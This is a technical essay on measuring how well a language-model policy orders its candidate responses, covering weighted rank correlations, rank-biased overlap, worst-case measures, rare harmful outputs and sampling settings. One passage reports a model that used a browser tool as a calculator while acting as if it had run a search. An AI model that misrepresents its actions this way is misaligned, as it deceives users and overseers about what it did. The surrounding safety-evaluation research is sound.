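The two policies score almost the same under hyperbolic weights, and AP correlation reverses their order. Someone who agrees that the top should count more still has to decide how much more. When two policies are this close, their scores on a single top-weighted measure may mostly reflect which measure the researcher chose.

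In *Weighting by Tying*, Henzgen and Hüllermeier (2023) object that most weighted measures commit the researcher to a fixed weighting scheme. In their alternative, the researcher rates each gap between neighbouring positions from 0 to 1 by how much the difference matters. The distance between two positions is the sum of the gaps between them, capped at 1, and a discordant pair counts less when this distance is small. With gaps of 1, 1, 0.5 and 0 for five responses, swapping the last two incurs no penalty, but moving gibberish from fifth place to first still incurs the full penalty for its pairing with the best response. The gaps can also be set to emphasise the bottom of the list or both ends, so the researcher needs a separate argument about which positions matter.

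### Rank-biased overlap

AP correlation and the weighted taus need both rankings to contain the same items, but search engines often return different documents, and researchers see only the first part of each list. Yilmaz and colleagues suggest using only the items that the lists share, but this discards information. Two engines could have entirely different first pages and still get a perfect score of 1 if the few documents they shared were in the same order.

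*Rank-biased overlap* (RBO), which Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, designed for such lists, compares sets of top items instead of pairs. The *agreement* at depth d, A(d), is the number of items that appear in the top d of both lists, divided by d. In the notation that Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, use for agreement and persistence, RBO is a weighted average over all depths:

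RBO = (1 − p) × Σ p^(d−1) × A(d), summing over d = 1, 2, 3, …

Rank-biased overlap (RBO) is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with nothing in common. The *persistence* p, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weights fall with depth. Tan and Clarke (2014), in *A Family of Rank Similarity Measures based on Maximized Effectiveness Difference*, explain RBO with a model of a reader who starts at the top and, after each result, continues with probability p or stops with probability 1 − p. The chance of stopping at depth d is (1 − p)p^(d−1), so RBO is the expected agreement between the parts of the two lists that the reader sees. On average, the reader stops after two results if p = 0.5 and after ten if p = 0.9.

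The lists A B C F G and A C D B H share one item at depth 1, one at depth 2, two at depth 3, and three at depths 4 and 5, so their agreements are 1, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 3/5. At p = 0.5, the first five depths contribute 0.774 to RBO. The deeper ranks carry only about 0.03 of the weight, so RBO must lie between about 0.79 and 0.80, however the lists continue. Webber and colleagues built these bounds into the measure. As a researcher sees more of the lists, the lower bound never falls and the upper bound never rises.

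Lists that share only some items can also arise with language models, for example if a researcher compares the 20 most probable of 1,000 candidates with the 20 best. The usual test doesn't need a measure that handles partial overlap, because both rankings cover the same fixed set of candidates in full. In short lists, a high persistence also makes the scores misleading. Tan and Clarke call 0.9 a typical value for search, but in a list of five it puts 59% of the weight beyond the last response. If the calculation stops at the fifth place, two identical rankings score only 0.41. If it counts agreement beyond that point as complete, opposite rankings score 0.74. Lowering the persistence to 0.5 reduces this second score to 0.15.

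RBO is also not a correlation, as Vigna points out, so reversing a list doesn't produce −1. Vigna considers exponentially falling weights like RBO's reasonable for very short lists or when only the first few items matter, but too steep for his weighted tau on large datasets. Of the two policies above, Q has the higher RBO at any persistence (again treating agreement beyond the fifth place as complete), because P loses all agreement at depth 1, while Q loses only some at depths 3 and 4.

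*A Flexible Resource for Top-Weighted Comparisons Between Sets and Rankings* (Moffat, Mackenzie and colleagues, 2025) provides a Python package, rbstar, with RBO and three related measures. *Rank-biased precision* compares a ranking with an unordered reference set, which suits prompts where an automatic checker only passes or fails each response. With p = 0.5, a policy that ranks the only two passing responses first and fourth scores 0.5 + 0.0625 = 0.56. *Rank-biased recall* compares an unordered set with a reference ranking. *Rank-biased alignment* compares two rankings, as RBO does, but bases each shared item's weight on the average of its two ranks. The package also handles ties.

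### The analogy with search users

The strongest evidence for top weighting in search comes from users' behaviour. In the Yahoo! click data that Kumar and Vassilvitskii used, the click-through rate was 48.8% for the first result, 14.6% for the second and 2.7% for the tenth. Hyperbolic weights over ten results would give these positions 34%, 17% and 3%, which roughly matches the click data but understates the first result's lead. Some of that lead reflects quality rather than position, because a good search engine usually puts the best result first.

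Kumar and Vassilvitskii's generalised distances let a researcher set the weights from such data. One version weights each swap of neighbouring positions by the click-through rate that a result loses by moving down, which is 34 percentage points from first to second place and zero from ninth to tenth. Their distances also account for similarity, so swapping two near-duplicates adds little to the distance. A policy would therefore be penalised only slightly for preferring "heart attack" to "myocardial infarction" in a response.

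They prove that their weighted version of tau is within a factor of three of a similarly weighted measure of how far items have moved. In their experiments, the two weighted measures also agreed with each other more closely than the unweighted ones did on which queries a search engine had handled worst. This suggests that the exact calculation may not matter much, but both measures could still be unsuitable because they share the same emphasis.

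Tan and Clarke define the distance between two rankings as the largest possible difference in their scores, whatever the items are worth. Any score for the quality of a list of results can be used. Under rank-biased precision with a persistence of 0.5, swapping the two best of five responses can change the score by at most 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, while swapping the two worst can change it by at most 0.03. These weights have a practical meaning if the score describes how people actually use the list.

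Top weighting also makes sense when a developer must choose one model from several. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares six reward models' scores on its benchmark with the quality of the text each model helped to produce. It uses top-weighted measures because developers mainly want to identify the best models. When each reward model picked the best of 16 responses, the agreement was 0.57 by RBO, 0.34 by a weighted tau and 0.26 by Spearman's correlation. It was 0.92 by normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which adds up the items' values with a logarithmic discount for rank and divides by the best possible total.

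These four numbers describe the same two rankings, so a figure like 0.92 means little unless the reader knows which measure produced it. *Standardization of Weighted Ranking Correlation Coefficients* (2025) points out that random rankings need not average zero under weighted coefficients, so even zero isn't a common baseline. However, Ma and colleagues' benchmark did better than two older ones on all four measures, so the choice of measure did not affect their main comparison.

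Researchers also use top weighting to study the internal workings of models. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) uses Vigna's measure to compare which components perform best in a general-purpose model and in a medical version of it. The order of the weak components matters little there because the comparison focuses on the strongest ones.

The analogy is weaker for a policy's ranking of its own responses. A search user sees a list and usually starts at the top, so a result gets attention partly because of its position. Someone using a chatbot usually sees only one response, sampled from the policy, so a response's rank affects the user only through the probability that the policy writes it.

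A response's rank is a poor guide to how likely the policy is to write it. The second-ranked response may be almost as probable as the first or a million times less probable, but hyperbolic weights give it half the weight of the first either way. If the candidates come from other models, the policy may almost never write any of them, including the one it ranks first.

The analogy holds better when a system picks the top-ranked response. In best-of-n sampling, the user sees only the response that the reward model scores highest, so the order of the others doesn't affect the output. This supports giving the top more weight when testing the reward model, but the ranking is the reward model's, not the policy's.

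A mistake is also harder to recover from when the user sees only one response. A search user can skip a useless first result and try the second, but a chatbot user who receives a harmful or false answer has no other responses to choose from and may not realise that the policy could have written a better one.

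## The case for watching the worst responses

Injuring a user with a dangerous answer is worse than wasting their time with a useless one. Top-weighted measures barely distinguish the two, because both belong at the bottom of the list. Suppose that, in the example of five responses, D is gibberish and E is a fluent answer that recommends a lethal drug dose. A policy that ranks them A B C E D gives the dangerous advice more probability than the gibberish, yet it scores 0.90 on hyperbolic weighted tau. A policy that only swaps the two best responses scores 0.67.

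### Reversing both lists

To emphasize the worst responses, a researcher can reverse both rankings and then apply a top-weighted measure. The worst response is then first in the quality ranking, so it has the most weight. For hyperbolic weighted tau, this changes the weight of the item at rank r from 1/r to 1/(n + 1 − r). Ordinary tau stays the same, because reversing both lists leaves every concordant pair concordant.

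| Policy ranking | Kendall's tau | Hyperbolic weighted tau | The same, with both lists reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B A C D E | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| A B C E D | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| A B E D C | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.20 |
| E A B C D | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Policies P and Q from the previous section are the orderings B A C D E and A B E D C. They almost tie when the top has more weight, but P scores much higher when the bottom does. In the last row, the dangerous response ranks first. That error involves both ends of the list, so both weightings penalise it equally. Bottom weighting therefore adds information mainly about mistakes within the low end.

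Reversing the lists does not work well for every measure. AP correlation is still insensitive to how far a response is misplaced, giving 0.50 to both A B C E D and E A B C D on the reversed lists, unless the researcher also swaps the roles of the two rankings.

Sanatgar, Dolati and Amini (2020), in *A General Class of Weighted Rank Correlation Measures*, derive a top-sensitive and a bottom-sensitive coefficient from Spearman's correlation. In their example, two consumers rank nine aspects of a product. They agree exactly on the three most important aspects but put the other six in nearly opposite orders. Spearman's correlation is 0.43, the top-sensitive coefficient is 0.60 and the bottom-sensitive one is 0.23. (Applying the top-sensitive coefficient to the reversed lists would give 0.27.) These values use p = 2, where the parameter p controls how strongly the coefficients emphasize the top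 or bottom. At p = 5, the top-sensitive coefficient is 0.87 and the bottom-sensitive one is 0.01.

All bottom-weighted measures depend heavily on what the quality ranking puts last. If raters judged only helpfulness, they may have placed gibberish below a fluent but dangerous answer, and the coefficient would mostly measure whether the policy avoids gibberish. Using it to assess safety requires a quality ranking that accounts for harm.

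### Where the last good result falls

Search researchers have also studied the worst case, but usually for the worst-served person rather than the worst item. *Recall, Robustness, and Lexicographic Evaluation* (Diaz, Ekstrand and Mitra, 2023) starts from *recall*, originally the share of all relevant documents that a search finds. For ranked lists, the paper ties recall to someone who needs every relevant document, such as a lawyer looking for evidence. If the relevant documents are at ranks 1, 2 and 9, the lawyer has to read nine results to find them all, so the position of the last relevant document shows how well the ranking serves this user.

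The position of the last-ranked relevant document also determines how badly a ranking can serve users who need only some of the relevant documents. They may have already read the others, or need a detail that only one document contains. With m relevant documents, there are 2^m − 1 possible sets that a user might need, or seven sets for three documents. Diaz and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of search scores, the worst-off user is the one who needs only the last-ranked relevant document. Among the people who supply the content, the worst-off is likewise the one whose relevant item comes last, such as a musician whose song is ranked below the other relevant songs. The researchers' ethical argument draws on John Rawls's difference principle, which judges an arrangement by how it treats whoever is worst off, whereas an average over users can be high even when a small group does badly.

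Comparing only the position of the last relevant document produces many ties. Search systems return only part of the full ranking, and Diaz and colleagues assume that any relevant documents a system fails to return are at the bottom, so two systems that both miss something often tie. To break ties, they use *leximin*, a rule from the economist Amartya Sen. They compare the positions of the last relevant documents first, then the second-to-last ones if those tie, and so on. They call this method *lexirecall*.

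Lexirecall's best-case counterpart is *lexicographic precision*, which compares the first relevant documents in two rankings and moves down the list only to break ties (Diaz, 2023, *Best-Case Retrieval Evaluation*). Suppose one ranking has its relevant documents at ranks 1, 2 and 9, and another has them at 2, 3 and 4. Lexicographic precision rates the first ranking higher because its first relevant document is at 1 rather than 2, while lexirecall rates the second higher because its last relevant document is at 4 rather than 9. Diaz describes the best-case view as optimistic and risk-seeking. Lexicographic precision also distinguishes systems far better than the usual score for a first relevant result. In one TREC collection from 2021, that score tied on 81% of pairs of rankings, compared with 0.2% for lexicographic precision.

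A top-weighted score may not show how well a ranking serves the worst-off user. In simulations with random rankings, Diaz and colleagues found that average precision and NDCG agreed with the worst-case order on only 53% to 56% of pairs, little better than chance. The worst case was easier to predict for real systems. When they returned long lists, lexirecall, the worst-case measure, agreed with NDCG about as often as it did with a standard recall measure. But the researchers warn against assuming that good results at the top predict the worst case, because the results a small group needs may rarely appear there.

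Lexirecall also produced fewer ties than standard recall measures and, on long lists, showed more statistically significant differences between systems. It lost this advantage when systems returned few results. A test of policies would avoid that problem because the policy ranks every candidate.

Comparing policies with lexirecall would protect a user who needs an unusual kind of good answer. It would not specifically protect anyone from harm, because lexirecall uses only the positions of the good responses. If one bad response ranks above the last good one, the result is the same whether that bad response is gibberish or lethal advice. A researcher could adapt the method by treating harmful responses as the "relevant" ones and reversing each policy's ranking. The last harmful response in the reversed list is the policy's most probable one, so the policy that originally ranked its most probable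 harmful response lower would win the comparison.

### The worst prompt

Averaging over prompts can hide failures too. *Pessimistic Evaluation* (Diaz, 2024) compares systems by their results on the queries they handle worst. A system that scores 1, 0 and 0 on three queries has a higher average than one that scores 0.3 on each, but leximin, which compares the lowest scores first, ranks the second system higher.

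Ranking systems by leximin instead of average score can change their order considerably. In most of the search and recommendation datasets that Diaz analysed, tau between the two orders was between 0.2 and 0.6, and one system fell from 6th place to 36th. The tie-breaking is essential, because 83% of the systems in one TREC task tied when compared only on their worst score.

Diaz suggests worst-case analysis for evaluating safety, but a single prompt can decide the comparison, so a single labelling error could too. To address this, Diaz proposes averaging over several neighbouring positions in the sorted list of scores, which makes the method more like an ordinary average. Leximin also has no advantage over the average when every score is pass or fail, as in many safety tests, because both then rank systems in the same order.

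### Rare responses at deployment scale

The most practical reason to watch the worst responses is that a deployed model writes enough replies for even rare failures to occur. If each reply has a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful, 100 million replies will contain about 100 harmful ones. A tester who draws 1,000 replies has a 99.9% chance of finding none, and would need to draw about three million for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

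*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a small sample can miss. Five small open models were given 313 harmful requests without any tricks to bypass their safety training. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 samples per request, it had responded harmfully at least once to 74%. The figures for the safest model were 0.3% and 18%. The sample size also affected which model looked safer. One Llama model responded harmfully to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more after 1,000 samples each.

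Since drawing 10,000 samples for every request is expensive, they use *importance sampling*. They first make an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations. They sample k responses from this version, have a judge model label each one as harmful or not, and correct for the fact that the unsafe version writes harmful text far too often. The estimate is

(1/k) × Σ h(yᵢ) × π(yᵢ | x)/q(yᵢ | x)

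where π is the original policy, q is the unsafe version, and h is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise. If the unsafe version writes a certain harmful response with probability 0.01 and the original does so with probability 10⁻⁷, each occurrence counts as only 10⁻⁵. The method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. Plain sampling with 500 replies would find nothing 95% of the time at that rate.

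The estimated probability that the model Phi-4 would respond harmfully to one request rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand when the researchers used the riskiest of 25 innocent paraphrases. A candidate set built from a single wording of a prompt could easily miss this risk.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small set of queries to forecast how bad the worst query in a much larger set will be. For each query, they measure the probability p that it produces an unwanted behaviour. They then take the ten highest values of p, fit a straight line between −log(−log p) and the logarithm of the average number of queries needed to find one that risky, and extend the line to forecast for larger numbers of queries. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the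 true value. Across all settings in their main misuse experiment, 72% of forecasts were that close, and the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

They also found that the total risk can be high even if no single query is very risky. For example, 100,000 queries that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful reply have a 63% chance of producing at least one. The forecasts assume that users will send the same kinds of queries as the testers, which an attacker who adapts to the model may not do. Most of the misuse forecasts track the probability of one particular harmful text, which takes little compute but leaves out every other way of wording the same instructions.

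OpenAI has checked similar forecasts against real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took past ChatGPT conversations and had a new model write the next reply. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The largest miss for GPT-5.4 was for using the browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, which was forecast to occur 1.7 times per 100,000 replies but occurred 35.2 times. Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, although they did better on most behaviours whose rates changed substantially.

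This method cannot reliably detect very rare failures. As Williams and colleagues acknowledge, a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million (the chance is about 10%).

### What an order leaves out

All three of these projects estimate probabilities, which a rank measure discards. Suppose three policies correctly rank A, B and C above the gibberish D and the dangerous response E, and that each receives the same prompt 100 million times:

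| | Policy R | Policy S | Policy T |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of D (gibberish) | 2 in 1,000 | 2 in a billion | 1 in 10 trillion |
| Probability of E (dangerous) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in a trillion |
| Kendall's tau | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Hyperbolic weighted tau, both lists reversed | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| Expected number of times the policy writes E | 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |

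Policies R and S both have perfect scores, although R writes the dangerous response a million times as often as S does. T is the safest of the three but has the lowest tau, and bottom weighting lowers its score further. This seriously weakens the case for bottom weighting, because a measure meant to catch dangerous policies scores R above T.

Training on pairs can also make a model less safe while improving the order of its responses. Preferred responses can become less probable during DPO training, which is called *likelihood displacement*. For example, the preferred response's probability might fall from 0.60 to 0.30 while the rejected one's falls from 0.10 to 0.01. The odds of the preferred response over the rejected one rise from 6 to 30, but the probability of all other responses rises from 0.30 to 0.69, and some of those may be harmful. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) reports that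 training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe prompts reduced its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%.

For severe harms, a developer needs an estimate of the total probability of harmful responses and a limit to compare it with. A developer who expects 100 million replies and would accept one harmful reply on average needs a limit of 1 in 100 million. Showing that the probability is below this limit by plain sampling, with 95% confidence, would take about 300 million replies with no harmful ones. As *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out, when a behaviour is much rarer than one in the number of samples, the observed rate is almost always zero, whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹ and proposes a way to score the estimates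 themselves, since an underestimate can miss a real failure and an overestimate can waste testers' effort.

Search evaluation offers a precedent for scoring harm separately. TREC's 2020 Health Misinformation Track had one task for ranking helpful documents above harmful ones and another for finding all the harmful documents, according to *University of Copenhagen Participation in TREC Health Misinformation Track 2020* (2021). The following year, *UPV at TREC Health Misinformation Track 2021* (2021) reported separate scores for helpful and harmful results, so good results at the top could not offset harmful ones.

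Defenders of rank measures can reply that an order is sometimes all anyone can measure reliably. Angell and colleagues' method requires access to the model's weights, which most outside researchers don't have for commercial models. It also relies on a judge model that makes mistakes. If the judge wrongly labels one harmless reply in 1,000 as harmful, a plain sample of a million replies with one truly harmful reply will appear to contain about 1,000 harmful ones. Comparisons can still be correct when the absolute figures are badly wrong. For behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, Williams and colleagues correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time, though they were often wrong about its size.

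But that evidence is about ranking models by how often they misbehave, and the reply is weaker for candidate responses. A researcher who ranks candidates by raw probability already has the probabilities and can report them. Severity is harder to quantify. Raters can often agree that one response is more harmful than another without being able to say how many times worse it is. In that case, a ranking is a fair record of what they know.

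Bottom weighting is the right choice when someone uses a ranking to reject things. For example, they might use a reward model to discard the worst tenth of a training set, or a judge model to choose which replies a human moderator checks first. Mistakes at the low end then determine which harmful texts get through, while the order of the good ones has no effect. A policy doesn't reject its low-ranked responses and may still write them.

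## What sampling reaches, and which ranking should set the weights

A chatbot user usually gets a single response sampled from the policy, so the average quality of these samples is a natural measure of how well the policy serves its users. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) defines a policy's expected welfare similarly, as the average value that raters place on the responses it samples. Unlike a rank measure, this average reflects how much each mistake in the order lowers quality.

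### The cost of a swap

Suppose a candidate set has K responses with probabilities p₁, …, p_K and qualities q₁, …, q_K, and that the probabilities sum to 1. (If the policy can also write other responses, divide each probability by the candidates' total.) The policy's expected quality is Σ pᵢqᵢ. Picking a candidate at random would give the plain average of the qualities, q̄. To compare the two, start with a single pair and multiply its probability gap by its quality gap:

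(pᵢ − pⱼ)(qᵢ − qⱼ) = pᵢqᵢ + pⱼqⱼ − pᵢqⱼ − pⱼqᵢ

Now add this up over all pairs. Each response belongs to K − 1 pairs, so the first two terms add up to (K − 1) Σ pᵢqᵢ. The last two terms cover every product of one response's probability and a different response's quality. If these also included each response's own product, they would add up to Σp × Σq, which equals Kq̄ because the probabilities sum to 1. Without those products, the total is Kq̄ − Σ pᵢqᵢ. Subtracting this from the first total leaves K Σ pᵢqᵢ − Kq̄, and dividing by K gives

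expected quality − q̄ = (1/K) × Σ (pᵢ − pⱼ)(qᵢ − qⱼ), summing over all pairs

Concordant pairs add to expected quality, and discordant pairs subtract from it. Kendall's tau keeps only the sign of each pair's product, while top-weighted measures keep the sign and replace the product's size with a weight based on rank.

The expansion for a single pair also shows how much a mistake lowers expected quality. If two responses swap probabilities, the other responses' contributions stay the same, so expected quality changes by exactly the gap between the pair's probabilities times the gap between their qualities.

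Suppose the five responses A to E have qualities 10, 8, 5, 2 and 0, and the policy gives probabilities of 0.50, 0.25, 0.15, 0.07 and 0.03 to its first to fifth choices. If it ranks them correctly, its expected quality is 7.89, compared with a plain average of 5. Swapping A and B lowers expected quality by 0.25 × 2 = 0.50, while swapping D and E lowers it by 0.04 × 2 = 0.08. The quality gap is 2 in both cases, so the roughly sixfold difference comes entirely from the probabilities.

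AP correlation penalises the first swap 4 times as much as the second, hyperbolic weighted tau 3.3 times as much, and quadratic weighted tau about 12 times as much. Top weighting is therefore right for this example, and the weights should ideally decay at a rate between hyperbolic and quadratic.

Other numbers can reverse this conclusion. If the policy's first two choices had probabilities of 0.38 and 0.37, swapping A and B would lower expected quality by only 0.02, less than swapping D and E would. If E were dangerous advice with a quality of −50, swapping D and E would lower expected quality by 0.04 × 52 = 2.08, about four times as much as swapping A and B at the original probabilities. The formula supports top weighting when probability gaps are larger near the top and quality gaps are not much smaller there.

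Rank weights are also a poor guide to pairs far apart in the list. For a policy that ranks all five responses correctly, the table below compares each pair's share of the policy's advantage over a random pick with its share of the total weight under each measure.

| Pair | Share of the advantage | Kendall's tau | Hyperbolic weighted tau | AP correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 3% | 10% | 16% | 25% |
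| A and D | 24% | 10% | 14% | 8% |
| A and E | 33% | 10% | 13% | 6% |
| D and E | 1% | 10% | 5% | 6% |

The pair of the best and worst responses contributes a third of the advantage, but AP correlation gives it no more weight than the pair of the two worst responses. A response that moves a long way in the ranking also becomes discordant with the responses it passes, which partly offsets this problem.

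The probabilities of long responses usually differ by much more than in this example. If three candidates have log-probabilities of −80, −95 and −110, the first is about three million times as probable as the second. The policy's expected quality over these candidates is then almost exactly the quality of the first candidate, and the order of the other two makes almost no difference. Length-normalised scores are much closer together, but they aren't probabilities, so they can't be used as p.

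The formula also needs qualities on a numerical scale, but most datasets contain only comparisons. Halpern and colleagues explain that when raters differ, comparisons alone cannot reliably identify the response with the higher average value, even if there are only two responses. Suppose a third of raters value one response 4 points more than another, while the other two thirds value it 1.05 points less. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the raters would choose each response about half the time, as they would if everyone were indifferent. Yet the first response is worth about 0.63 points more on average. A researcher with only comparisons can know the sign of a quality gap without knowing its size, and may therefore have to use ranks.

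### Worst first or best last

Two policies can make very different mistakes and have the same tau. Policy U puts the worst response first and keeps the rest in order (E A B C D). Policy V puts the best response last and keeps the rest in order (B C D E A). Each has four discordant pairs, so tau is 0.2 for both. With the same probabilities and qualities as before, expected quality is 4.11 for U and 5.85 for V, because U writes the worst response half the time, while V writes the second-best response half the time and the best one only 3% of the time.

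A top-weighted measure can favour U or V, depending on which ranking supplies the weights. AP correlation normally uses positions in the policy ranking, which gives −0.04 for U and 0.50 for V. To use positions in the quality ranking instead, a researcher can compare each candidate with those above it in that ranking and count how many of these pairs the policy orders correctly.

For U, the shares are 1/1, 2/2, 3/3 and 0/4, because only E is out of place. They average 0.75, so AP correlation is 2 × 0.75 − 1 = 0.50. For V, they are 0/1, 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4, which average 0.479, so AP correlation is −0.04. The scores have switched places. Hyperbolic weighted tau does the same:

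| Measure | Policy U (worst first) | Policy V (best last) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kendall's tau | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| AP correlation, weights from the policy ranking | −0.04 | 0.50 |
| AP correlation, weights from the quality ranking | 0.50 | −0.04 |
| AP correlation, average of both | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Hyperbolic weighted tau, weights from the policy ranking | −0.16 | 0.37 |
| Hyperbolic weighted tau, weights from the quality ranking | 0.37 | −0.16 |
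| Hyperbolic weighted tau, average of both | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Expected quality | 4.11 | 5.85 |

Weights from the policy ranking mainly penalise bad responses that the policy ranks high, while weights from the quality ranking mainly penalise good responses that the policy ranks low. Averaging the two gives U and V the same score, so, like tau, it doesn't distinguish between them.

Expected quality agrees with the policy-rank weights here, and there is good reason to prefer these weights when a user gets a single draw, because the policy writes its top-ranked response most often. But they don't always give the better policy the higher score. If the qualities were 10, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0, with A far better than the rest, expected quality would be about 2.9 for U and 1.6 for V. U would score higher because it writes A a quarter of the time.

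The formula takes a pair's probability gap from the policy and its quality gap from the raters, so neither ranking alone can determine the right weight. A researcher who has trustworthy numbers for both should calculate expected quality directly. Rank weights are a substitute when one set of numbers is missing or unreliable.

### Papers and software use different conventions

A reported AP correlation may not show which ranking set the weights. Yilmaz and colleagues take the weights from the estimated ranking, which for a policy test is the policy ranking. If neither ranking is the truth, they suggest computing the correlation with each ranking setting the weights and averaging the two values. *The Treatment of Ties in AP Correlation* (Urbano and Marrero, 2017) also takes the weights from the estimated ranking. In its example, the true order is A B C D E F and an observer gives C A B D F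 E, so the AP correlation is 0.32. Taking the weights from the true order instead would give 0.52.

Vigna describes the AP correlation of one list with respect to another and takes the weights from the second. If the second list is the reference, as "with respect to" suggests, this is the opposite of Yilmaz and colleagues' convention. In Vigna's own weighted tau, one function assigns each item a rank and another turns ranks into weights, so the ranks can come from a source other than the two lists being compared. For example, a developer could rank candidates by how often users ask for that kind of answer.

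Two widely available programs also treat their inputs differently. By default, the weighted tau in SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, is the average of two results, one weighted by each list. With the rank option set to None, the weights come from the first list only, and swapping the lists in SciPy's own example changes the result from −0.42 to −0.72. In Urbano and Marrero's R package for AP correlation, the function in *R/tauAP.R* takes its weights from the second list. Someone who wants policy-rank weights needs to put the policy's scores first in SciPy, with rank set to None, and second in R.

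SciPy's option can produce the wrong weights in two other ways. Setting it to False ranks the items by the order in which they are stored, so a shuffled candidate set gets arbitrary weights. A user can also supply ranks, but the most important item must have the lowest number, which is the opposite of the convention in SciPy's other statistical functions, as its documentation notes. Ranks that increase with quality, as is usual, would emphasise the worst responses.

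A paper should therefore name both the measure and the ranking that sets its weights. For U and V, the choice of ranking affects the result far more than the choice between AP correlation and hyperbolic weighted tau.

### How the sampling method changes the cost

So far we have compared U and V assuming that the system draws one response at temperature 1. Other ways of sampling change how much each part of the order matters. For simplicity, we first assume that they act on whole responses, although real systems apply temperature and top-p to tokens.

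A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. At T = 0.5 this means squaring, which turns the five probabilities into about 0.734, 0.183, 0.066, 0.014 and 0.003. The penalty for swapping the two best responses then rises from 0.50 to 1.10, while the penalty for swapping the two worst falls from 0.08 to 0.023. The ratio between the penalties rises from about 6 to about 47. At T = 2 it falls to 2.3, so a high temperature makes the order of the poor responses matter more.

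Greedy decoding is the limit as T approaches 0. The policy always writes its first choice, so a ranking mistake matters only if it changes which response comes first. Top-p also has a sharp cut-off. The first three choices have a combined probability of exactly 0.90, so with p = 0.9 the policy never writes the other two. Swapping the fourth and fifth has no effect, but swapping the third and fourth changes which responses the policy can write.

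In best-of-n, however, a good response only has to appear among the draws for the scorer to find it. If a response has probability p, the chance that it appears at least once in n draws is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Policy V ranks the best response last and gives it a probability of 3%, yet it appears at least once in 16 draws 39% of the time. U gives the same response a probability of 25%, which raises that figure to 99%.

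The table shows the expected quality of the response that the user receives, assuming that the scorer always picks the best of the draws.

| Sampling method | A B C D E | B A C D E | A B C E D | U: E A B C D | V: B C D E A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy | 10.00 | 8.00 | 10.00 | 0.00 | 8.00 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 9.16 | 8.06 | 9.14 | 2.44 | 6.94 |
| Temperature 1 | 7.89 | 7.39 | 7.81 | 4.11 | 5.85 |
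| Top-p of 0.9 | 8.61 | 8.06 | 8.61 | 4.11 | 6.17 |
| Best of 4 | 9.86 | 9.36 | 9.86 | 8.62 | 8.08 |
| Best of 16 | 10.00 | 9.98 | 10.00 | 9.98 | 8.77 |

V is better than U when the user gets a single draw, but U is better with four or more draws and a perfect scorer. U's high probability for the worst response then does little harm, because the scorer discards that response whenever a better one is drawn. V's problem is more serious, because the scorer can't select a response that the policy hasn't generated. Quality-rank weights favour U, so they are the better choice in this case.

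But even quality-rank weights don't describe best-of-n well, because drawing a good response at least once matters more than ranking it first. The loss from swapping the two best responses is 0.50 with one draw and only 0.02 with 16. With n draws, a response with a probability of 3/n appears at least 95% of the time, so raising its probability further helps little. It is more useful to check whether each good response has a large enough probability for the number of draws. A response ranked second with a probability of one in a million will almost never appear in 16 draws, while one ranked tenth with a probability of 5% will appear 56% of the time.

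Combining methods can remove a good response altogether. If V samples with a top-p of 0.9, it never writes A, no matter how many responses it draws. This is a reason to avoid low top-p settings and low temperatures for best-of-n, although they improve V's average when it draws only once.

Scorers also overrate some responses, and more draws make it more likely that the sample includes one of them. If the scorer wrongly ranked E first, best-of-16 from V would return E 69% of the time, although a single draw from V produces it only 7% of the time. Best-of-16 from U would return E almost every time.

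### The settings that providers expose

Developers can no longer choose most of these settings for several leading commercial models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature, top-p and log-probability options from requests in which the model reasons before replying. Users cannot turn reasoning off for GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so these options are never available for those models, but they can turn it off for GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The temperature restriction predates GPT-6. In the forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a developer quotes an error message that rejects a temperature of 0.1 and allows only the default of 1.

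Anthropic has also tightened its rules on sampling settings. In 2025, its migration guide for Claude Sonnet 4.5 allowed developers to set either temperature or top-p, but not both. The *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells them to omit both, along with top-k, which limits each draw to the k most probable tokens. Some values for these settings return an error.

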